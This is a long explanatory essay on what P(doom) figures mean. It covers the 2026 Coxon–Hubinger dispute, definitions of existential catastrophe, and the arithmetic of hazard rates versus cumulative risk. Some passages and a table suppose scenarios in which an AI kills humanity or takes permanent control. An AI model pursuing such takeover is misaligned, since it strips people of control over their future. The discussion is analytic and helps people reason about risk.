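# Can existential risk be measured as a probability? What P(doom) means, and why the heat death of the universe is not its maximum

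## What people mean when they put a number on doom

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is how likely somebody thinks it is that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe, usually because of artificial intelligence. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity early or permanently removes most of the value its future could have had. Existential risk is the possibility of such an event, or its probability over a stated period. People give their P(doom) as a percentage. The investor Marc Andreessen has said 0%, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%.

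For more than a decade, the term circulated mainly among AI researchers and the people who argue with them online. Most of the public first heard it in September 2026.

### The September 2026 dispute

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). It became a dispute about probability when Evan Hubinger replied. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He agreed with Coxon, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than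 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than the sharpest human minds.

The figure was Hubinger's own, not the company's, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out, and he later said that the risk from current models was low. Coxon's post gave a deadline but no probability. Reporters soon mixed the two up. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gave his figure as the chance of destruction "by 2030". The summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade", though the article itself has it right. By December, L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*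 was attributing the 10% to Coxon. These are small slips, but ten years from September 2026 ends in 2036, and a 10% chance of extinction by then is much less alarming than a 10% chance by 2030.

The day after Coxon's post, Scribner wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of doom. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, put the danger at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In the *Financial Times* on 23 September, Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. That method works poorly for forecasts of human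 extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint in a CNN report carried by Scripps News, saying that a scientific claim has to be one that somebody could prove or disprove.

Nobody in the dispute answered the critics by claiming that the 10% was a measurement, but it is harder to establish what the speakers meant by it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside a laboratory 10% can express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. The two readings call for different responses. An airline that learned its planes crashed one time in ten would ground them and look for the fault. A researcher who says 10% because no argument has persuaded her to go much lower or higher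 is mostly describing the state of the arguments.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the dangers of AI. In comments from 2010, he used the term to criticise the people who now use it most. Tyler argued that organisations that warn of doom tend to form among those with the highest estimates of p(doom). Like other organisations, they want to grow, and because donors give in proportion to the danger they perceive, they will promote a large value. He was thinking of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

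This argument about incentives is a reason to discount what an interested party says, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Tyler did allow that the organisations' paranoia might turn out to be justified. In 2026, Axios reports, some readers had the same suspicion about Hubinger's post and took it for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The suspicion fits Coxon less well because, as Forlini notes, he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left.

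The term spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, Hinton left Google, and he and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, began to speak publicly about the danger. By December the *New York Times* was calling P(doom) Silicon Valley's "morbid new statistic". Shendruk quotes the phrase to object to the word "statistic". L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with popularising the term. Yudkowsky dislikes it and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

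Defenders of P(doom) have a fair point that words alone are less clear than a number. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her p(doom) and said she was an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, and she said it was more like 15%. Many people would call 15% pessimistic, and if Khan had only called herself an optimist, they would have thought she agreed with them.

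### One label, several questions

A number removes the vagueness of "optimist" only if everyone knows what it is a number of. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that they do not, and lists some of the things people have meant:

- AI kills us within five to ten years.
- AI kills us within 80 to 200 years.
- We die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across the board, supposing that somebody does.
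- We die shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, supposing that somebody does.

King says there are about ten more. In a footnote, he reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills us, and that many people also count other dangers, such as nuclear war.

Some of these questions are nested. If AI kills everyone within ten years, it has also done so within two hundred, so the second probability cannot be smaller than the first, and Fridman's cannot be smaller than either. The conditional versions do not fit into that order. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us, but that nobody will build it for a century, can consistently put the chance of doom at 95% if it is built and 1% within ten years.

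King more usefully observes that the answer to each version depends on a different dispute. Whether language models can lead to AGI at all matters a great deal to someone asking about the next ten years, but hardly matters to someone asking what happens once superintelligence exists, where people disagree about how hard alignment will be. Two people can therefore argue at length about a dispute that has little bearing on the version they are discussing.

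All of King's four involve death. A reader who replied beneath the essay pointed out that existential risk also includes outcomes where humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, and imagined a conversation in which this causes confusion. One speaker gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning loss of control. The other gives 5%, meaning death, though he thinks loss of control is 95% likely and considers it an acceptable tradeoff. She concludes that he expects things to turn out well. They agree almost exactly about what AI will do but disagree about whether that would be acceptable, which they never discuss.

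Published P(doom) figures refer to different outcomes. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told CNN, in a report that Scripps News ran, that he means literally everyone on the planet dying. Shendruk defines P(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But Axios reports that Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. One person may also give different figures for different outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover. Lists of P(doom) values generally print the 50%.

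### Four ideas from probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means an event cannot happen and 1 means it is certain to. A fair die has a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, of landing on a four, and 5/6 of landing on something else, since the two must add up to 1. A ">" sign makes a figure a lower limit, so Hubinger's ">10%" is consistent with both 11% and 95%. Shendruk's table lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%", which rules out only a probability of 0.

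A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". The probability that both happen is the product:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gave his P(doom) as 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether this differs a great deal or hardly at all from Hubinger's 10%. Someone who accepts Irving's 50%, and who sees a one in five chance that superintelligence will arrive soon enough to do its damage within the decade, gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%, for doom by that route in the decade.

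Most people who state a P(doom) are stating a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, again from 0 to 1. AISafety.info compares it to watching a match and thinking that team A has a 20% chance of winning, even if the two teams have never met. One way to make that 20% precise is to treat it as the credence at which odds of 4 to 1 against team A are fair. If a spectator with a credence of 0.2 takes a bet that pays her £1 if team A fails to win and costs her £4 if it wins, she expects to gain 0.8 × £1 and lose 0.2 × £4, which cancel out. She doesn't need a record of past results to have this credence.

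That sum is already an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses one to explain why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 × about 8.3 billion people). This assumes that 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save 830,000 lives in expectation. The 8.3 million is also an average over possible futures: in nearly all of them the mathematicians make no difference to whether humanity survives, and in a very few they save everybody.

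The size of that risk reduction and the P(doom) it starts from are both judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such judgements mislead the governments that rely on them.

Heat death is the state in which the universe has no usable energy left, so no life or computation can continue. It bears on P(doom) because the sense that King attributes to Fridman has no deadline. If the cause is also left out, the question becomes whether humanity will ever come to an end, and the answer is very probably yes, even if nobody ever builds another computer. Someone answering that question and someone who shares Hubinger's worry about the next ten years could both call their number P(doom).

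Hubinger's 10% therefore raises three questions. Which event does it refer to, from what cause, by what date and under what assumptions? Is it based on a measurement, or does it only express how confident somebody feels? Does it help anyone decide what to do?

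## Why extinction in the end is not what existential risk means

The heat death of the universe will end humanity if nothing else does first, so a person who puts the probability of human extinction at 10% is not giving humanity a 90% chance of living forever. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes this as a reason to reject the simplest definition of the event P(doom) is supposed to be about. She argues that dying out early would be a catastrophe, but that dying out after lasting as long as thermodynamics allows would not be one in any sense relevant to a decision.

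Few people would dispute that. But an end can only be early compared with something, and it takes some work to say what.

### Who has to die out

The simplest definition of existential risk is the risk that the human species goes extinct. Heat death is one objection to this definition, and the word "species" is another. If our descendants changed so much over a million years that biologists would classify them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct although no disaster had happened. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, adds in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that such a change might be very desirable, so permanently preventing it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

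Greaves also allows for other successors, including AI, provided they have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that she thinks make humans special. Where they live doesn't matter to her, so it would not be an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets. But aliens flourishing elsewhere would not make up for the death of everybody here. She arrives at a definition of existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

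The word "sentient" in Greaves's definition matters a good deal for AI. Bostrom's definition mentions only intelligent life, by which he means life capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If an AI killed everyone and carried on doing science but felt nothing, that would be extinction by Greaves's definition, but by Bostrom's, Earth-originating intelligent life would arguably have survived. Bostrom would still call the outcome an existential catastrophe, as a case of "flawed realization", which covers futures with advanced technology but little of value.

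How existential risk is defined can affect what people work on. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that an AI revolution that killed every human would not end human-originating civilisation. People whose only aim was to keep that civilisation going would therefore have no reason to work on alignment. They could succeed completely even if literally everyone on the planet died, which is the outcome Nate Soares told CNN he fears.

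### Catastrophes with survivors

Even a careful definition of extinction leaves out much of what worries people who study existential risk. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

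In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a world regime whose surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think, plausibly, that the worst of the damage came when the regime took power, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

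Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures the whole of that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys nearly that much value. Replacement by successors whose lives go as well as ours would have gone does not count, because hardly any value is lost.

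This definition counts the loss that actually follows an event, and nobody can know at the time how large that loss will be. People under a new world dictatorship could not be sure they were living through an existential catastrophe, because the regime might yet fall. The definition also has an odd consequence. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the delay affects which people are later born. A century later, through events nobody could have predicted, this leads to a permanent dictatorship. By this definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks we could accept this. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians, since refusing was, as far as anyone could tell, just as likely to end in disaster.

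Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude the pedestrian, but it would also exclude the standard cases. On this view, most of the value lost through early extinction is in the life that never happens afterwards. Greaves prefers to count the value that one could expect an event to destroy, rather than the value it turns out to destroy.

### The expected-value definition

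On the definition Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction and the loss is permanent. The probabilities behind that expected value are, for her, the ones the available evidence supports. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

Here E(now) is the expected value as things stand, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected value lost if X happens, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is just as vague.

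One of her test cases is a dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The values that follow are invented. Let E(X) be 0 and E(now) be 100. Say that a future spent under the dictatorship is worth 5, and that if people escape they are back to 100. Then

E(C) = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The takeover lowers the expected value by 100 − 5.95 = 94.05. With α at 90%, the threshold is 0.9 × (100 − 0) = 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape were 20%, E(C) would be 24 and the loss would be 76, which meets the threshold when α is 50% but not when it is 90%. Setting extinction at 0 is only a convenience, because adding 1,000 to every value would leave the differences unchanged.

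On this definition the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if people later get lucky and escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who proposed an expected-value definition in 2015, call such an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They add that if the chance of escape is lost instead, humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe. That is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. With the numbers above, losing the 1% chance lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a small loss compared with the first.

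Any threshold for what counts as an existential catastrophe leaves out smaller losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes governments deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk that bioterrorists will kill everyone this century falls from 1% to 0%, but the future becomes permanently 5% less valuable because the new government is more authoritarian and leaves less room for cultural and moral diversity. If a future without either problem is worth 100, forming the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, even though it also lowers P(doom).

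The word "permanent" in Greaves's definition rules out a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. Without that word, the definition would count the case, because expected value could drop as much as it would in extinction. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and excludes it to keep attention on dangers that people actually face. That seems sensible, but it means her definition leaves out an atrocity that could be as bad, by her own measure, as extinction.

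### Secret Lock-in

There are two ways to suppose that an event happens, and they can give different values of E(C). Greaves separates them with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and hope to win within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Intuitively, the catastrophe is the takeover, but it is unclear what to say about the day, if it comes, when people find out that the regime is permanent.

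Conditioning on an event means revising probabilities as you would if you learned that it had happened. Suppose people give the regime a 10% chance of being permanent, and suppose, with invented values again, that the future is worth 5 if it is permanent and 100 if it isn't. The expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5. Now suppose they discover evidence that raises the chance of permanence to 99%. Conditioning on that discovery gives an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, a loss of more than 93%. The discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened.

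Imaging means working out how things would go if the event happened and everything it doesn't cause stayed the same. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent, just as pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't make it rain. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, and the expected value stays at 90.5. In most of the futures this calculation covers, people have convincing evidence that a regime will last for ever, but it is going to fall. Imaging would be a perverse way to respond to news, but its purpose is to work out what an event causes.

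Greaves favours imaging, though not strongly. She notes that calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, since there is plausibly no way to make this bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

Imaging requires a careful description of the event. Suppose that before the takeover the future was worth 100, and that the evidence already gave any such regime a 10% chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers the expected value only to 90.5, which is far from the threshold. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if one images on "a dictatorship takes over that nobody will ever be able to remove". Similarly, "AI takes control" and "AI takes control for good" are different events with different probabilities, and perhaps only the second counts as doom.

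### Premature compared with what?

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Taken literally, this includes heat death. In his 2013 definition, he added the word "premature", so that it covers "premature extinction" and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development.

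Bostrom uses "premature" to mean before humanity reaches technological maturity, whenever that may be. Technological maturity is the point at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum that is feasible. If humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies in the heat death of the universe, Bostrom counts that as an existential success. He counts it as an existential catastrophe, of a kind he calls permanent stagnation, if progress stops for good not far above today's level and people live on until the sun overheats the Earth in about a billion years.

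In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). He sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and includes cases where a little of the potential survives or there is a remote chance of recovery. Like Bostrom, he thinks that humanity merely getting stuck could qualify. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic. Greaves regards Ord's and Bostrom's definitions as essentially equivalent.

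Greaves objects to the word "potential". If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, then hardly anything reduces it. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. A dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping makes the best possible future much less likely, but no less good. Greaves argues that once you account for how likely the good futures are, you are talking about expected value and might as well say so. She also considers measuring potential by what would happen if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. That excludes too much, because in many of the scenarios that worry people, humanity doesn't follow that course.

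An end could be early compared with the physical limit, the best future we could achieve, or the future we can expect.

The physical limit is the easiest to state, and it is enough to show that dying in the heat death is not dying early. But if we use no other limit, nearly every other end is premature. A civilisation that flourished across many galaxies for a trillion years and died out a little before the last usable energy ran out would have died early. The probability that humanity dies early in this sense is presumably close to 1, because one fatal accident in all that time would be enough. We would therefore learn almost nothing about AI from a P(doom) defined this way.

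Measuring against the best achievable future has a different drawback. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to get extremely lucky counts as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the best futures are thousands of times better than a pleasant one could expect everyone to live happily for a million years and still give a P(doom) of 90%.

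Greaves's formula uses the expected future, which avoids both problems, but the baseline then depends on how pessimistic a person is. Suppose permanent stagnation is worth 5 and the alternative 100. An optimist who gives stagnation a 5% chance expects a future worth 95.25 on average. Stagnation would reduce that by 90.25, or about 95%. A pessimist who gives it a 95% chance expects a future worth 9.75 on average. Stagnation would reduce that by 4.75, or about 49%, so the formula would not count it as a catastrophe for him even if α is 50%. Greaves herself notes that when a bad outcome is already very close to certain, escaping it would be a eucatastrophe, but its arrival is close to being the status quo.

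The choice among these measures matters for futures in which people survive or last a very long time. It makes no difference if an AI kills everyone in 2036, because humanity will have died early by all of them.

### If extinction would not be a loss

All of Greaves's value definitions assume that early extinction would be enormously bad, but not everyone agrees. The assumption follows naturally from totalism, the view that an outcome's goodness is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, because extinction removes so many lives from the sum. The implications of "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, are less clear, because people who will never exist are arguably not worse off for it. Some other views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness, and some people hold that humans harm other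 animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement.

Cremer and Kemp make a related criticism of the whole field in *Democratising Risk*. The field's dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, defines existential risk in terms of the loss of very large quantities of value, not human extinction. A reader who takes "existential risk" to mean the risk that we all die may therefore accept many ethical assumptions without noticing.

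Greaves answers that people who don't mind early extinction still have a use for the concept, since they are likely to regard a permanent worldwide tyranny, for example, as a disaster on this scale. They would just need to measure catastrophes differently. Someone who doesn't mind extinction because humans harm animals could count only the value of human lives.

That answer preserves the concept but does not fix the formula. If extinction is neither good nor bad, the bracket on the right is zero, and any loss exceeds α times zero, so even a mild recession counts as an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the bracket is negative, and even an event that changes nothing meets the definition. Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if early extinction is very bad.

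Bostrom avoids part of the problem by counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whether or not it would be bad. Two people with opposite ethical views can then agree on the probability of extinction while disagreeing about whether it would be bad. This works for extinction and permanent stagnation, which he defines descriptively, but not for flawed futures, because someone has to judge that they are flawed.

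The disagreement is mostly about people who would never be born. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fine for an AI to kill the eight billion people alive now, and someone who uses P(doom) to mean the probability of those deaths doesn't need to take a position on population ethics.

### Extinction and disempowerment

The definition affects P(doom) figures most in scenarios where AI takes control but doesn't kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent human disempowerment, meaning that humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may survive and even prosper. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the way humans conserve giant pandas.

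The possibility is not far-fetched. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources of an AI in control, so a very slight motive to keep people alive might be enough. It might not be enough if the AI were in such a hurry that waiting a month would lose it much more than one part in a million. Paul Christiano distinguished losing control from mass death in a statement that Axios quoted in September 2026. He wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that we will "permanently lose control of it", and that if that happens "most people could die". He presents the deaths only as a possibility, and refers to most people rather than everyone.

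The table shows how much this can matter. It gives an imaginary forecaster's views about the rest of the century and whether each outcome counts as doom under four definitions.

| Outcome | Probability | *Homo sapiens* extinct | Intelligent, sentient life extinct | Humans extinct or under AI control for good | Most of the expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that feels nothing kills everyone | 5% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
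| AI takes permanent control, spares some people and creates little of value | 15% | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sentient AIs replace humans and flourish | 3% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Human dictators take permanent control | 5% | no | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 72% | no | no | no | no |
| **P(doom)** | | **8%** | **5%** | **23%** | **25%** |

The forecaster can honestly report a P(doom) of 5%, 8%, 23% or 25% from the same set of beliefs, depending on which outcomes count as doom. No one can convert one figure into another without seeing the rows. The 23% and 25% figures are close, but one includes successors who flourish and the other includes human dictators.

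*Levels of Doom*, an essay from the online discussion of AI risk, describes how mixing up these outcomes confuses arguments. When somebody argues that AI will probably kill everyone, a listener who thinks AI would spare us dismisses the argument, although much of it, if sound, would still show that we will lose control. Conversely, a speaker who fears extinction may frame the case as one about existential risk, which is easier to defend because it includes disempowerment. But not everyone minds disempowerment, and the essay observes that many people already feel disempowered and are all right.

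Disempowerment is also harder to date. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing decisions to AI gradually, until they can't reverse the process. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and argues that this overlooks a slower route, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. For catastrophes with delayed effects, such as climate change, Ord's estimates are based on when the point of no return is reached. By that rule, doom could arrive by 2036 without anyone having died from it or noticed it.

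## How the time span changes the number

Hubinger and Toby Ord have both put the risk from AI at about 10%, but Hubinger's estimate is for ten years and Ord's is for a hundred. Ord gave his figure, 1 in 10, in *The Precipice*, and recalled its time span in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. If we spread his risk evenly over the century, each decade gets about 1%, so Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade is roughly ten times Ord's. The real gap is probably larger, because Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors.

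### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at some time before a stated date. The easiest way to get from one to the other is through the chance of survival. Humanity gets through two decades only if it gets through the first and then, having done so, gets through the second, so we multiply the two chances. If h₁ is the hazard in the first period, h₂ the hazard in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n periods is

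S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(n). The periods don't have to be independent of one another, because each hazard already supposes that humanity has survived up to that point.

If the hazard is 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the cumulative risk is about 65%. This is less than the sum of the ten risks, 100%, because the second decade's 10% applies only to the 90% of futures that reach it, and later decades' risks apply to even fewer. After a thousand years, the chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000.

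Hubinger gave no figure for any decade after the first, so the 65% isn't his estimate. Whether the hazard should stay at 10% depends on where the danger comes from. If people build superintelligence once, and it either does what they intend or doesn't, most of the danger will have passed if humanity survives. If every new generation of AI brings another chance of disaster, a constant hazard is closer to the truth.

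### One in six

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Besides the 1 in 10 for AI, he gave 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In the 2024 talk, he thought that nuclear risk had gone up and climate risk had gone down, but that none of the figures had moved far.

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred. The cumulative risk would pass 50% after just under four centuries.

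A small error in the risk per century becomes a very large error in the chance of surviving a hundred centuries. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". If the true risk were 1 in 18 per century, a third of his 1 in 6, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 1 in 300. Few people could say with any confidence which of the two is closer to the risk this century, but over ten thousand years the difference changes the chance of survival by a factor of more than 200,000.

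Ord thinks a hazard this high is unsustainable, so humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. If the hazard halves every century, from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/24, the chance of survival is 83% after one century, 76% after two and 73% after three, and it never falls below 70%. The table compares this with a constant hazard and with one that falls more slowly.

| Hazard | Survives 1 century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives for ever |
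|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 every century | 83% | 16% | 1 in 80 million | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on | 83% | 60% | 41% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 and so on | 83% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last two rows start with the same two hazards, and the hazard keeps falling in both, but only the halving hazard leaves any chance of surviving for ever. The halving hazards never add up to more than 1/3, however many centuries we include. Cumulative risk can't be greater than the sum of the hazards, so the chance of survival is at least 2/3. In the third row, the sum of the hazards grows without limit, but so slowly that humanity still has about a 9% chance of surviving a million centuries. That chance keeps shrinking towards zero. Provided no single hazard equals 1, cumulative risk approaches 1 over time unless the later hazards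 shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In *What is existential security?*, Aird (2020) takes this to require that the risk per year either keeps falling or is extremely low and roughly stable. The third row shows that a downward trend may not be enough. A low, stable risk may not be enough either, unless the time span is limited. Over a billion years, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a risk of one in a million per century, and a 99% chance if the risk is one in a billion per century.

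These calculations assume that we know the hazard. *The Stern Review* of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of work discussed below. Suppose we find the two rates, 0.1% and 0.01%, equally credible. Over 10,000 years, the higher rate leaves almost no chance of survival and the lower one leaves 37%, so our overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the two rates first and then compounding the average would give 0.4%, which is wrong because it ignores that a humanity that has lasted thousands of years probably faced the lower rate. So even if the true hazard never changes, we should expect a lower hazard in a distant century, if humanity reaches it, than we should expect now.

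Paul Christiano gives a more general warning about multiplying many probabilities together. In a January 2021 comment under *AGB's Quick takes*, he observes that surviving a billion years looks very improbable if we describe it as a billion separate events, one for each year. But we can also describe humanity going extinct next year as billions of separate events, in which Alice dies, Bob dies and so on. He thinks both descriptions are weak reasons for confidence. A single cause could kill both Alice and Bob, and a single change, such as a lasting ban on some weapon, could make many years safer.

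### Adding the heat death

Now add a last period, the heat death of the universe, with a hazard close to 1. Say it is 99.9%, to leave some room for mistakes in our physics. An optimist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of lasting until then, and a pessimist gives it 1%. The optimist's probability that humanity ends at some time or other is

1 − 0.9 × 0.001 = 99.91%

and the pessimist's is 99.999%. They could hardly disagree more about the future, but their answers to the question "Will humanity ever end?" are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

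The question excludes the heat death if it names AI as the cause, or if it asks only about existential catastrophes, since an end that late is not premature. Either version can still mislead if it has no date. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity in every century, indefinitely, has an undated P(doom) of practically 100%. If someone else thinks there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity in the next ten years, and none after that, his P(doom) is only 10%, even though he thinks the coming decade is about a hundred times as dangerous as she does. If they both gave figures for doom by 2036, it would be clear that he is more alarmed.

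The doomsday argument is a way to estimate when humanity will end, assuming that it will. It treats your place in the order of human births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. According to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, you are roughly the 117 billionth human. A random draw has a 50% chance of coming from the middle half of all births. If yours does, between 156 billion and 468 billion people will ever live and, at 132 million births a year, the last of them will be born 295 to 2,659 years from now. By the same reasoning, there is about a 10% chance that the last birth comes within 98 years. The 10% matches Ord's figure for AI, although the argument uses no facts about AI or any other danger. The main objection is that you were more likely to exist if a great many people ever live. A random draw is a thousand times more likely to give your exact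 birth rank if the total is 200 billion people than if it is 200 trillion, but with 200 trillion there are a thousand times as many people you could have been. If your existence counts as evidence in that way, the two effects cancel out and your birth rank doesn't help predict the date. Philosophers still disagree about whether it does count.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who write about existential risk often use cumulative risk where they should use the hazard rate, which he calls period risk. His main example comes from Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a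 hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

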